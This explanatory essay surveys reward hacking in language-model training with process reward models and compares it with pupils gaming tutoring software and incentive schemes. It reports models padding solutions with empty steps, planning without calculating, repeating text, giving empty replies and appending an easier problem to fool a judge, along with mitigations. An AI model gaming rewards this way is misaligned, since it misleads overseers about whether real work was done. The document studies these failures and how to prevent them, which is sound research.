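Asking a judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts gave mixed results. The average rate of false acceptance fell from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent for the large Qwen model but rose from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent for the small one. Giving the large model only the response and the reference answer, without the question, worked better on school maths problems, where its false acceptances fell from 87.6 per cent to zero. They fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to decide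 whether an answer is right.

An overseer could also replace the judge with a program that compares answers by fixed rules, so a promising opening alone should not earn a reward. But such programs can misjudge real answers. A rule-based checker called math-verify was right only 67 per cent of the time on the easier of the two standard tests, which mixes numbers, formulas, multiple-choice answers and text.

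## Why do language models scored step by step repeat themselves or stop before the answer?

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so a language model can receive many rewards for one answer instead of a single score for the whole answer. Depending on how training combines the step scores, the language model may add steps that do nothing, write a plan without carrying it out, or put the whole solution into one step.

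### From labelled steps to rewards

To train a process reward model, engineers cut solutions into steps, often wherever there is a blank line, and label each step. Labelling by hand is slow. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) notes that PRM800K, the most widely used collection, needed 800,000 human labels to cover just 12,000 problems. A cheaper method is to have a language model finish the solution several times from each step, then label the step with the share of those attempts that reach the correct answer.

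The reward model then learns to predict the probability that each step is correct. Its error is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label, as with a reward model trained on human comparisons.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a process reward model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics with 7 billion parameters. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs a score, trained that layer on PRM800K, and then trained the whole model. This model was good at choosing between finished answers. Another language model wrote 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. A single answer was right 42.4 per cent of the time, the most common answer 57.4 per cent, and the answer the reward model rated highest 62.6 per cent.

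Engineers can also use the scores as progress rewards while a language model learns. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, give the quantity that training then tries to maximise, on average, as

α(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) + C − β log(π/π₀)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the step scores and α is their weight. C is 1 if the final answer passes an outcome check and 0 if it fails. The last term discourages the learner from drifting too far from its starting model. It compares π, the probability the learner assigns to its solution, with π₀, the probability the starting model assigns to the same solution.

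### Ten steps or three

If every step scores 0.9, a solution with ten steps earns 9 and one with three steps earns 2.7, even if the reasoning is equally good. Giving the step scores a small weight α only increases the number of extra steps needed to outweigh a correct answer. At α = 0.02, each extra step adds 0.018, so 56 extra steps add more reward than a correct answer that earns 1. If the scores are probabilities, they are never negative, so even a bad step that scores 0.1 raises the total.

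If a repeated step scores as well as the original, a language model can earn the reward again by rewriting the step, as Fido does by walking up the path again, and only the limit on the answer's length stops it. Unlike Fido, the model repeats itself without returning to an earlier state, because it can't erase what it has written.

Engineers who use process reward models to choose between finished answers usually rate each answer by its lowest step score. By that measure, the ten-step and three-step solutions both get 0.9. Cheng and colleagues blame the mismatch between this rule and the sum of step scores used in training, which would explain why a reward model that works well for picking answers can work badly for training.

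### Steps with nothing in them

Gao and colleagues found the problem in 2024, when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on MATH. They rewarded one version only for correct answers. A second also received a learned estimate of whether the whole answer was right, and a third also received scores for each step from a process reward model. Neither addition did better than rewarding correct answers alone. The learned estimate made little difference, perhaps because checking the answer already gave the same information more accurately. With step scores, solutions grew longer and had many more steps.

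In one example, the learner had to find the tenth term of a sequence. The first five steps of its solution scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Each later step was a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji, and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. There were so many of these steps that the solution scored about 146 in total, while a correct answer was worth 1.

To confirm the cause, Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions by hand. Adding nonsense steps at the end or repeating a step from the middle raised the summed score far above the original's. Penalising length or dividing the score by it didn't solve this, because repeating the last sentence often enough still pushed the score above the original's.

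### Plans without answers

Cheng and colleagues found that summed scores can also teach a model to stop too soon. The table follows one solution from their training. The first three steps say how to approach the problem, and the other six try to carry out the plan. Their reward model gave negative scores to steps it classified as wrong. Training makes a step more likely if its value in the third or fourth column is positive, and less likely if negative. For simplicity, the values leave out the usual comparison with other attempts.

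| Step | Score | Sum of scores from this step on | Value under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With summed scores, only the three planning steps become more likely. Step 4 is correct, but it becomes less likely because mistakes follow it. Planning is safe because a general statement about method is rarely wrong, while every calculation risks a negative score. So the model learns to plan and skip the calculations.

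One trained model was asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. It wrote seven steps with headings, suggesting which identities to use and finally proposing to add up the results, but it never calculated the answer.

Training with summed step scores collapsed after 25 updates. By the 80th update, the model averaged about 30 per cent on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5 per cent before training. Training collapsed just as early when a tenth of the problems also had an outcome check.

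### Taking the minimum

The method that Cheng and colleagues propose, called PURE, values a solution by its worst step. If w is the worst of n steps, the return from step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Every step up to the worst one gets the lowest score, because those steps led to it. Later steps get nothing, because they can't change the lowest score.

Most training software adds rewards up, so PURE adjusts each score first:

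rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)]

When T is small, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. At T = 0.1, which PURE uses in training, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 become about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.2, so their sum is close to the lowest original score. If every score is 0.9, the adjusted scores add up to 0.9 whether there are three steps or ten. The last column of the table uses the same formula with T = 1. Every step becomes less likely, and step 5, the first mistake, is discouraged most.

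With this rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. But an extra step can never raise the minimum score and may lower it, so the rule favours short replies. When Cheng and colleagues trained with step scores alone, the learner eventually replied with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. In the run they describe in detail, this began around update 270. The reward model scores steps from left to right, with no information about whether another will follow. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error, so it scored well. Every run without outcome checks had this problem.

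A poor choice of baseline also led the model to write single-step solutions. In one version, the baseline was the average step reward of other attempts at the same problem, and the program subtracted it from the reward for every step. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1 in total, while a one-step solution loses only 0.1. Blank lines marked the breaks between steps, so the model learned to avoid them and have its whole solution counted as one step. Spreading the baseline over tokens fixed this.

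### What a few outcome checks add

Cheng and colleagues added outcome checks for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems to prevent empty answers. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. AMC23, one of the five tests in the average, is a set of competition problems.

| Training signal | AMC23 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 47.5% | 39.5% |
| Outcome checks on every problem | 60.0% | 48.3% |
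| Step scores, minimum rule | 60.0% | 49.3% |
| Step scores, minimum rule, and outcome checks on 10% | 82.5% | 53.3% |

In the last result, nearly all the improvement in the average comes from AMC23. Without that test, the three trained versions average 45.3, 45.4 and 46.0 per cent. When Cheng and colleagues trained two other models, the combination did no better on AMC23 than the best single signal, though it still had the highest average over all five tests. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) lists PURE with outcome checks at only 70.0 per cent on AMC23.

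There is better evidence that outcome checks on a tenth of the problems make training more stable. With the minimum rule, combining these checks with step scores avoided the decline into empty answers. Models trained with step scores also learned faster, taking about 30 per cent as many updates as models trained only with outcome checks to reach the same accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems.

### When a correct answer hides repetition

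An outcome check covers only the final answer, not the steps leading to it. Cheng and colleagues saw the consequences when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a more general model, with the minimum rule, outcome checks and double the usual weight on step scores. They measured repetition by comparing the text starting at each point with the text starting at every other point and finding how long the two matched. They classed any score above 0.2 as highly repetitive.

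Until update 360, some wrong answers were long and repetitive, but no correct ones were highly repetitive. At update 361, the outcome check marked some highly repetitive answers correct, so training began to reinforce repetition. By update 365, rewards and accuracy had fallen sharply.

Cheng and colleagues tried giving such answers an outcome reward of 0 instead of 1, but this didn't help much. The model began to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which their measure of repetition couldn't detect. The process reward model also missed the repetition, because its training data contained no such text.

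### Linking each step to the final answer

Zhang and colleagues measured repetition with a simpler score. They count the runs of two or three words in a text and calculate

1 − (number of different runs) / (total number of runs)

The repetition score is the higher of the results for runs of two words and runs of three words. The text "try again try again try again" contains five pairs of neighbouring words but only two different pairs, so the formula gives 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 for pairs. If a text repeats a single word, its score approaches 1 as the text gets longer.

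When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with either an ordinary process reward model or one that learns to rank the steps of a solution, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the repetition score came close to its maximum. One answer to a question about an arithmetic sequence started sensibly, then repeated the heading "Sum of the first 9 terms" and finally the word "Let". Another, to a question about how many people in a town owned four things, turned into repeated instructions to find the values of a function that didn't appear in the question.

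To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate h(t), the probability that step t is the first to go wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that the solution is still on course after t steps is then

S(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)]

For a correct solution, training pushes S at the last step towards 1. For a wrong solution, it pushes S towards 0 and also teaches the model to identify the step with the first mistake. The language model then receives log[1 − h(t)] as the reward for step t.

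At the last step, S is the estimated chance that the whole solution is right, and these rewards add up to its logarithm. They are never positive, so padding can't raise the total. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of being the first mistake, the rewards for three steps add up to −0.32 and those for ten to −1.05. A harmless repeated step, with h = 0, earns 0.

The step reward is also a difference between two potentials, log S(t) − log S(t − 1), with no discounting. The guarantee of potential-based shaping, which Zhang and colleagues cite, offers little protection here because the version without outcome checks has no separate task reward to preserve, and its final potential isn't zero. The language model learns to maximise the predicted chance of being right, so the method depends on how accurate that prediction is.

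The accuracy on three tests was:

| Reward | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 71.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% |
| Outcome checks only | 76.2% | 62.5% | 30.0% |
| Linked step scores | 77.8% | 67.5% | 43.3% |
| Linked step scores and outcome checks | 80.4% | 72.5% | 33.3% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 43.3 per cent is 13 correct answers and 33.3 per cent is 10. More broadly, the linked scores did at least as well as outcome checks without using the answers during the language model's training, though the reward model had learned from solutions marked right or wrong.

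When the reward was the logarithm of ordinary step scores, answers became very short and accuracy on AMC23 fell to 45.0 per cent. A reward that is never positive encourages stopping early unless the reward model detects that the solution is unfinished. But answers also became short when Zhang and colleagues used 1 − h(t) as the reward, which is positive for nearly every step. Negative rewards adding up over more steps therefore doesn't explain every case.

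### Cutting a solution into more steps, or fewer

An overseer might try to remove the advantage of long solutions by rewarding the share of steps that are correct. Rahman and colleagues tested this with a reward model that writes a short explanation and a verdict for each step, followed by an overall verdict. With k correct steps out of n and an overall verdict y of 0 or 1, the reward was

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

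Repeating correct steps can't raise this reward above 1, but it can shrink the penalty for a mistake. A solution judged correct overall earns 0.979 with one wrong step out of 19, and 0.990 with one out of 39. Training magnifies this small difference because it compares attempts at the same problem and divides by how much their rewards vary. If half the attempts earn 0.979 and half earn 0.990, the longer ones get +1 and the shorter ones −1.

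The language model learned to split its steps into smaller ones. At training step 80, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. At training step 270, it solved the same problem in 39, with separate steps to say that the first number was written in base b and that the second was too. Both solutions were correct. Rahman and colleagues compared four ways of using the reward model, and this one gave the lowest accuracy.

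Another formula had the opposite effect. It gave each correct step a reward of 1 divided by the number of steps, so a correct step earned 0.05 in a 20-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution. Training compared individual steps across all attempts. Without a penalty to prevent it, the model put its whole solution inside one pair of step markers.

Rahman and colleagues also found that a language model could cheat on the overall verdict. Without rules about format, the model attempted the problem, then added a different one that it could already solve. In one case, it answered a question about walking speed incorrectly, then multiplied a matrix by a number, twice, and the reward model gave the response full marks. Within 50 to 100 training steps, two versions of the reward model were giving nearly every response full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. The remedy was to reject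 any response that gave more than one answer or continued after the answer.

### A critic that repeats its criticisms

Language models that judge other models' work can develop the same habits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to criticise two responses and then choose the better one. A model rewarded only for its choice can often succeed by luck, since a guess is right half the time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its criticisms were still flawed in 26 per cent of cases, according to an automatic comparison with human-written criticisms.

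They therefore added a progress reward for criticisms that matched the human ones. At first, they measured recall, the share of the human criticisms that the critic also made. The critic learned to produce far too many criticisms, because extra ones could raise its recall but never lower it. Its training reward rose while its test results got worse.

Wang and colleagues then switched to the F1 score, which also takes account of precision, the share of the critic's points that match a human one:

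F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a person made two points and the critic makes ten, including both. Recall is 1, but precision is 0.2, so F1 is 0.33. The critic earned the extra reward only if F1 was above 0.5, so a long list of unrelated complaints no longer helped.

Late in training, the critic started repeating the same criticisms. Its responses became very long, and its reward for criticism rose while its reward for choosing correctly fell. One possible reason is that the model comparing the criticisms counted repeated points separately. If a critic makes one good point nine times and one bad point once, its precision comes out as 0.9 instead of 0.5. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the comparison model to check for repeated arguments first. They don't give figures for how common the repetition was or how much this helped.

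They also gave the extra reward only when the critic made the right choice. This limits the damage because a critic can't make up for a wrong choice with more criticism. A critic that chooses correctly can still gain by repeating points, up to the fixed size of the extra reward. The benefit was small in their tests. The scores they list for seven tests average 63.4 per cent with this condition, 62.8 without it and 61.6 with no reward for criticism. They report an average of 64.8 with the condition, which doesn't match the seven scores.

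### Capping the scores or taking differences

Gao and colleagues proposed two simple changes to step scores. The first, called Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

min(r − η, 0)

At η = 0.8, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0, and the word "nothing", which scored 0.13 in the paper's example, gets −0.67. Padding therefore can't raise the total reward. Like the minimum rule, this rule can only penalise a step, but it adds up the penalties, so several bad steps lower the total more than one does. If the overseer sets η too high, even good steps are penalised, and the language model again has a reason to stop early.

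The second change, called Delta, uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps and leaves the last step to the outcome check. If every step scores 0.9, the differences are all 0. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so the total stays within a fixed range however long the solution is. Gao and colleagues found that both changes made training more stable in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

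### Rewarding a better chance of success

A step can be correct without bringing the answer any closer, as when a model restates the question. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore reward each step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They estimate that chance by having a second language model, the *prover*, complete the solution many times from each point. They then train a reward model to predict the changes.

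Let qₜ be the prover's chance of success after step t. The progress reward for the step is

qₜ − qₜ₋₁

Suppose the chance of success is 0.3 at the start and rises to 0.5 after a useful first step. The second step restates the question, which leaves the chance at 0.5, and the third raises it to 0.8. Each step's reward is the change in that chance, so the rewards are 0.2, 0 and 0.3. If the reward were the chance of success itself, the restatement would earn 0.5, and ten restatements would earn 5.

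This resembles potential-based shaping with the chance of success as the potential and no discounting. Over a whole solution, the intermediate terms cancel and leave qₙ − q₀. Once the solution is finished, its answer is either right or wrong, so qₙ equals the outcome reward C. With a weight of α on the progress rewards, the total is

C + α(C − q₀) = (1 + α)C − αq₀

The starting chance q₀ depends only on the problem, so a correct solution always earns more than a wrong one, and its length makes no difference. The usual rule requires the final potential to be zero. Here it isn't, but that only increases the reward for a correct answer.

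Unlike ordinary shaping, the training method credits each step only with its own change to the prover's chance of success, not with the changes that later steps bring. Training therefore doesn't encourage the language model to make a mistake just to earn a reward for correcting it. The final outcome still affects the credit each step receives.

A weak prover fails from almost every point and a very strong one succeeds from almost every point, so most steps barely change either prover's chance of success. If the prover is the learner, the progress rewards add nothing, because ordinary training already uses the same comparison. Setlur and colleagues found that a good prover differs enough from the learner to distinguish the learner's useful steps from its useless ones, and can even be weaker than the learner.

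In tests on Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the method reached the same accuracy as training on a learned outcome score with about one fifth to one sixth as much data, and its final accuracy was more than 6 per cent higher. These gains depend on a learner that sometimes makes useful steps and a prover that identifies them. When Prakash and Buvanesh used a similar method on maps that their learner could never solve, the learner's success rate stayed at zero.

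### Is it worth scoring steps at all?

Cheng and colleagues note that the team behind DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model released in 2025, listed process reward models, which score each step, among its unsuccessful attempts. Setlur and colleagues put the benefit of earlier automatically trained process reward models at only 1 to 2 per cent over learned outcome scores. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, training on answers worked better than training on step scores at three of five difficulty levels.

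Newer results are more encouraging, but they don't show that every step should earn its own reward. In the main comparison by Rahman and colleagues, the best method used a reward model that checked every step but gave a single verdict on the whole solution. A language model trained on that verdict averaged 47.4 per cent across six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9 per cent for one trained with the known answers. The reward model was also trained without known answers. Another language model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became that step's label.

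In a separate comparison on three of the tests, Rahman and colleagues used step verdicts as a filter. Training strengthened only the steps marked correct in solutions judged correct, and weakened only the steps marked wrong in solutions judged wrong. This raised average accuracy from 41.1 to 44.0 per cent, but only with a penalty on the number of steps. Without the penalty, solutions kept getting longer, and the reward model detected few mistakes in the long ones.

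A reward model that checks every step but gives one score for the whole solution removes the reward for padding. That score can still be wrong, as the added matrix problem showed. When the answers to some problems are known, checking the final answers to those problems is an easy safeguard.

### Agents that use tools

These experiments involved mathematics and written criticism, but the same arithmetic applies to AI agents that search the web, run programs or use other tools. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 for each search that runs without an error and 1 for a correct final answer. Repeating one search eleven times earns 1.1, more than the correct answer does. If the agent doesn't know how to find the answer, it earns the most by searching until it runs out of time.

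If the overseer rewards each search only the first time the agent makes it, the agent can keep rewording the query, just as the language model trained by Cheng and colleagues used near-synonyms to avoid a check for repetition. Comparing the search results would be a better test, because a reworded search that returns the same pages adds nothing.

A fixed penalty for every tool call is simpler, but it has to be smaller than the expected reward a useful call adds. If a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a search raises the chance of one from 40 to 55 per cent, the search adds 0.15. With a penalty of 0.2, the agent gets a higher expected reward by guessing.

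Some repetition is also useful. A programming agent should rerun the same tests after changing the code, because the results may differ. Setlur and colleagues argue that a language model may sometimes need trivial or repetitive steps to find an answer, and Cheng and colleagues point out that going back over earlier work can improve reasoning. A penalty for repeating a call should therefore apply only if nothing that could affect the result has changed since the last one.

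Rewarding the change in the chance of success would handle these cases without a separate rule. An identical search would earn 0, the useful one would earn 0.15, and a second run of the tests would earn something if it revealed a fault that the agent could fix. However, estimating that chance means completing the task many times from each point, which is practical for a short mathematics problem but takes a lot of computation for an agent that makes dozens of calls. It also requires a safe copy of the agent's surroundings, since an agent can't send a real email twenty times to test whether sending it helps.

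## Do students learn to perform the signs of work, and does rewarding effort ever help?

Pupils can behave like the agent that keeps rewording a search. When working on a computer, they can click for hints until the answer appears, type it in and move on. But in one of the large randomised trials of paying pupils, paying for work along the way did much better than paying for results.

### Getting the answer from the software

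A cognitive tutor is a program that sets exercises, responds to each step and offers hints. The student has to enter the right answer before moving on. Moving on therefore rewards visible progress, no matter where the answer came from.

In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) say students are "gaming the system" when they exploit the tutoring software to get answers. Some ask for hints in quick succession until the last one gives the answer. Others enter 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, or tick every box in turn. The researchers watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during a two-period lesson on scatterplots, observing each student about eight times for 20 seconds. They saw gaming in 3 per cent of observations, and 17 of the 70 students did it at least once.

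The more often students gamed, the lower they scored on a test after the lesson (a correlation of −0.38). Chatting about other things took up 11 per cent of the time, but its correlation with the score was only −0.19, which could be due to chance. The table compares the students who gamed the most with those who never gamed.

| Group | Students | Test before | Test after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed in more than 10% of observations | 8 | 8% | 44% |
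| Never gamed, similarly low first score | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Never gamed, all | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The first two groups started level and ended 24 points apart. With only eight heavy gamers, even this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Students who found the lesson hard may also have both gamed more and learned less. *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* (2005) reports that frequent gamers learned 38 per cent less, after allowing for their first test scores.

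Unlike Fido, these students finish. But they produce correct answers without the knowledge the answers are supposed to show, so this is imitation rather than a reward loop. Boredom probably doesn't explain the gaming, because heavy gamers spent about as much time as other students on chatting, staring into space and other distractions. Baker and colleagues suggest that gamers may care more about completing the lesson than learning from it, or may game only on the steps they find hardest. If they game only on the hardest steps, even a little gaming would deprive them of the practice they most need.

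Gaming may be more common in other lessons. According to LearnLab's *Help abuse*, students in one geometry unit misused hints on 36 per cent of their actions, or 14 per cent if each burst of rapid clicks counts as one action. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* cites a study of 22 algebra lessons in which the lessons' features explained more of the variation in gaming than the students' characteristics did. Students gamed more when a lesson was abstract or ambiguous.

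### Practice that never leads to mastery

Many computer tutors keep setting problems on a skill until the student masters it. In *Wheel-Spinning*, Beck and Gong (2013) compared a student who never masters the skill to a car stuck in snow with its wheels turning. They counted a student as stuck after ten problems on a skill without mastery. By that definition, students were stuck in 31 per cent of student-skill pairs in one tutor and 38 per cent in another.

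This looks like Fido's pacing, except that nothing rewards the student for repeating. The reward is moving on, which the tutor withholds because the student hasn't earned it. The student is more like a language model that never earns a reward because its task is far too hard for it.

Rodrigo and Beck (2014), in *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, found support for this explanation among 116 students in the Philippines who used a scatterplot tutor. Their analysis suggests that confusion causes wheel-spinning, concentration prevents it, and boredom has no causal link to it. They conclude that students wheel-spin mainly because they don't understand the material, not because they lack motivation. They also found signs that wheel-spinning causes gaming. These conclusions come from a statistical analysis of classroom observations, which is weaker evidence than an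 experiment. But if they are right, some students start performing the signs of progress because they can't make real progress, and taking away the hints would leave them stuck.

### When the teacher gives the answer away

A teacher can also be so eager for a sign of progress that the sign stops meaning anything. Brousseau (1984), in *Le rôle central du contrat didactique*, takes an example from Marcel Pagnol's play *Topaze*. The schoolmaster Topaze dictates "des moutons" ("some sheep") to a pupil, who has to know that the plural ends in a silent "s". When the pupil gets it wrong, Topaze starts pronouncing the "s", and after more failures he almost gives the answer away. Brousseau points out that if the pupil then wrote the "s", his answer would no longer have anything to do with spelling.

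Brousseau called this the Topaze effect. Topaze lowers the standard until the pupil can meet it, while an animal trainer raises it as the learner improves. A pupil who notices this has a reason to wait, since each wrong answer brings an easier question. The scene is fictional, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common the effect is.

David Bloome and colleagues described a related pattern, "procedural display", in which teacher and pupils go through the motions of a lesson whether or not anyone learns the content. The teacher asks a question, a pupil answers, the teacher nods, and they turn the page. Approval could keep this going, but so could habit or a wish to avoid embarrassment, so the description alone doesn't show that rewarding visible progress is responsible.

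### Paying pupils for books, behaviour and test scores

Economists distinguish between paying pupils for inputs, the things they do in order to learn, and paying them for outputs, such as grades and test scores. In *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, Fryer (2010) reported randomised trials of both kinds of payment in 261 schools in four American cities. A lottery within each city decided which schools would pay pupils. Fryer concluded that paying for inputs raised achievement and paying for outputs did not.

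In Dallas, second-graders, aged about 7 or 8, earned $2 for each book they read. In Washington, older pupils earned money for attendance, good behaviour and three other things that each school chose, such as doing homework or wearing the uniform. In New York, pupils earned money for their scores on ten tests, up to $25 per test in fourth grade and $50 in seventh. In Chicago, ninth-graders earned $50 for each A, $35 for each B and $20 for each C, but they received half of this money up front and the other half only if they graduated from high school.

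The table shows the effects, in standard deviations, on separate tests that carried no payment. An effect of 0.1 would move a pupil from scoring higher than 50 per cent of the others to scoring higher than 54 per cent. The Washington figures come from the 2010 paper and the others from Fryer (2011), the published version of *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, which left Washington out.

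| City and grade | Paid for | Reading | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2nd | Books | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Washington, 6th to 8th | Attendance, behaviour and other inputs | +0.15 | +0.11 |
| New York, 4th | Test scores | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| New York, 7th | Test scores | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Chicago, 9th | Grades | −0.01 | −0.01 |

None of these effects is clearly different from zero. The published version makes a weaker claim than the 2010 paper, and it notes that the trials were too small to reliably detect effects below 0.15 and that payments are cheap enough for a smaller gain to be potentially worthwhile.

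The case for paying for inputs rests largely on results from Dallas, which differed between two groups of pupils. Pupils who took their reading test in English gained 0.17 if their school paid them to read books. Pupils in bilingual classes, who took a test in Spanish, scored 0.12 lower when paid, though this could be chance. The bilingual classes had read more books, 15.3 per pupil compared with 9.9, so the number of books was a poor guide to who was improving. Fryer suspects that reading in English interfered with the weakest pupils' Spanish, but he did not test this directly.

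The Dallas scheme protected well against both ways of faking progress. Pupils had to score at least 80 per cent on a computer quiz about each book, which made it harder to pretend to have read it. They could earn money for at most 20 books a semester and could take each quiz only once, so going back to a favourite book didn't earn them another $2, much as a learner gets nothing for revisiting a cell that gives a reward only once.

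The output schemes did little to improve the results they paid for. Seventh-graders in New York scored slightly lower than unpaid pupils on the final paid maths test, by 0.115 standard deviations, though they earned an average of $232 over the year, compared with $13.81 for pupils in Dallas. In Chicago, grades rose a little and pupils passed about half a course more, but their test scores didn't change.

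### Why pupils may not know how to earn the money

Fryer sent seven researchers to observe twelve New York pupils and their families, and ten classrooms. The pupils were excited about the money. When one school asked its pupils to propose a new school law, they voted almost unanimously to take the paid tests every day. After each test, the researchers asked what the pupils could do to earn more next time. The pupils struggled to answer, and suggested things like reading the questions more carefully or not racing to finish first. None of them mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help.

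The New York pupils wanted the reward and understood the rules, but didn't know which actions would lead to it. A pupil in Dallas only had to know how to read a book. Shaping is usually used for learners in the New York pupils' position, except that these pupils got some reward every time and had to work out how to get more.

Fryer gives three other possible explanations. Pupils may know what to do but lack the self-control to do it weeks before a test. They may think that test scores depend mostly on luck. Their effort may also achieve little without good teaching or help at home. We can't tell from the trials which explanation is right, because the cities also differed in the pupils' ages, the amounts paid and how long pupils waited for the money. Fryer and Allan (2011), summarising experiments in five cities, call the gains from paying for inputs modest but still recommend the approach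 for future programmes.

### A direct comparison in India

*Incentives for Effort or Outputs?* (Hirshleifer, 2021) compared rewarding effort with rewarding test results in a single trial of 45 classrooms in Mumbai and Pune. The pupils were in grades 4 to 6, and the trial ran over two maths units of about six weeks each. All pupils had the same exercises on tablets and took two tests at the end of each unit. One group earned points for working towards mastery of the exercises, another earned points for correct answers on the first test, and a third earned nothing. Pupils in both rewarded groups could earn up to about 200 rupees per unit to spend on small items such as erasers and chess sets.

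Hirshleifer measured learning with the second test, which earned nobody any points. Pupils paid for the exercises scored 0.58 standard deviations higher than unpaid pupils, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of about 72 per cent of the others. Pupils paid for the first test scored 0.24 higher than unpaid pupils, but this gain wasn't statistically significant in most versions of the analysis. The difference between the two paid groups, 0.34, was significant. Raising one pupil's score by 0.1 standard deviations cost about $0.32 when pupils were paid for exercises and $0.60 when they were paid for test results.

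The rewarded "input" was more than a sign of effort, because a pupil had to answer eight of the last ten questions correctly on the first try to master a set of exercises. Hirshleifer accepts that one could call this an intermediate output. She avoided rewarding time because pupils could have logged in and then done something else. She also notes that hourly wages were less effective than pay for each piece of work in workplace studies. Her trial is therefore strong evidence for rewarding partial results that a program can check, but it provides little evidence about rewarding hours at a desk.

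The second test drew its questions from the same pools as the exercises, which should favour pupils who had practised hardest, so the benefit might be smaller on a broader test. About a quarter of pupils didn't take the second test, though the share was similar in all groups.

Before the trial, Hirshleifer had also measured which pupils were "present-biased", meaning that they gave extra weight to immediate rewards. Rewarding exercises helped these pupils by 0.28 more than the others. They resemble learners with a low discount factor γ, so the pupils who most need frequent rewards may also be less likely to plan a loop to exploit those rewards, although the trial didn't test this.

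### When only part of the work can be measured

Paying for a task can draw effort away from everything else, even when the work is checked well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed mathematically that the best payment for a measurable task can be zero.

Take a builder who is renovating a house. Let t₁ be the time spent on care and attention to detail, which the owner can't measure, and t₂ the time spent on finishing by the agreed date, which the owner can. The value of the job is B(t₁, t₂). Both tasks add to it, but without any care the job is worth nothing, so B(0, t₂) = 0. The builder's personal cost depends only on the total time, t₁ + t₂, and is lowest at some total T. Up to that point the builder is content to work without extra pay, and beyond it would rather stop. The owner pays a fixed fee plus a bonus at rate α for measured speed. There are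 three cases:

- If α = 0, the builder works for T hours and has no reason to prefer either task, so is willing to divide the time as the owner asks. The job has a positive value.
- If α is above 0, every hour moved from care to speed raises the builder's pay at no extra cost. The builder moves all of them, t₁ falls to 0, and the job is worth nothing.
- If α is below 0, the builder neglects speed and also works for fewer than T hours, which is again worse than the fixed fee.

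Suppose the value of the job is t₁ × t₂ and T is 6 hours. With a fixed fee, the owner can ask for three hours of each, which gives a value of 9. With even a tiny bonus for speed, the builder spends no time on care, and the value is 0.

This result is so extreme because an hour of one task replaces exactly an hour of the other in the builder's costs. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general version, using teachers whose pay depends on how well they teach basic skills. Tests can measure these skills but not higher-order thinking. If the test has no random error, the best rate of pay for basic skills is

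α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of slightly more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder it becomes to add effort on thinking skills as effort on basic skills rises, and C₂₂ is how much harder it becomes as effort on thinking skills rises. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort (on thinking skills) that each extra unit of measured effort (on basic skills) displaces. A teacher with no bonus for thinking skills still puts effort into them until more would become a burden, and extra work on basic skills makes the teacher reach that point sooner.

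If an extra hour on basic skills is worth 3 and displaces half an hour of work on thinking worth 4 an hour, the best rate to pay for basic skills is 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. If it displaces a whole hour, the formula gives −1, so paying for basic skills does harm. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking (C₁₂ is negative), the best rate is above 3. Randomness in test scores also lowers the best rate if teachers dislike risk.

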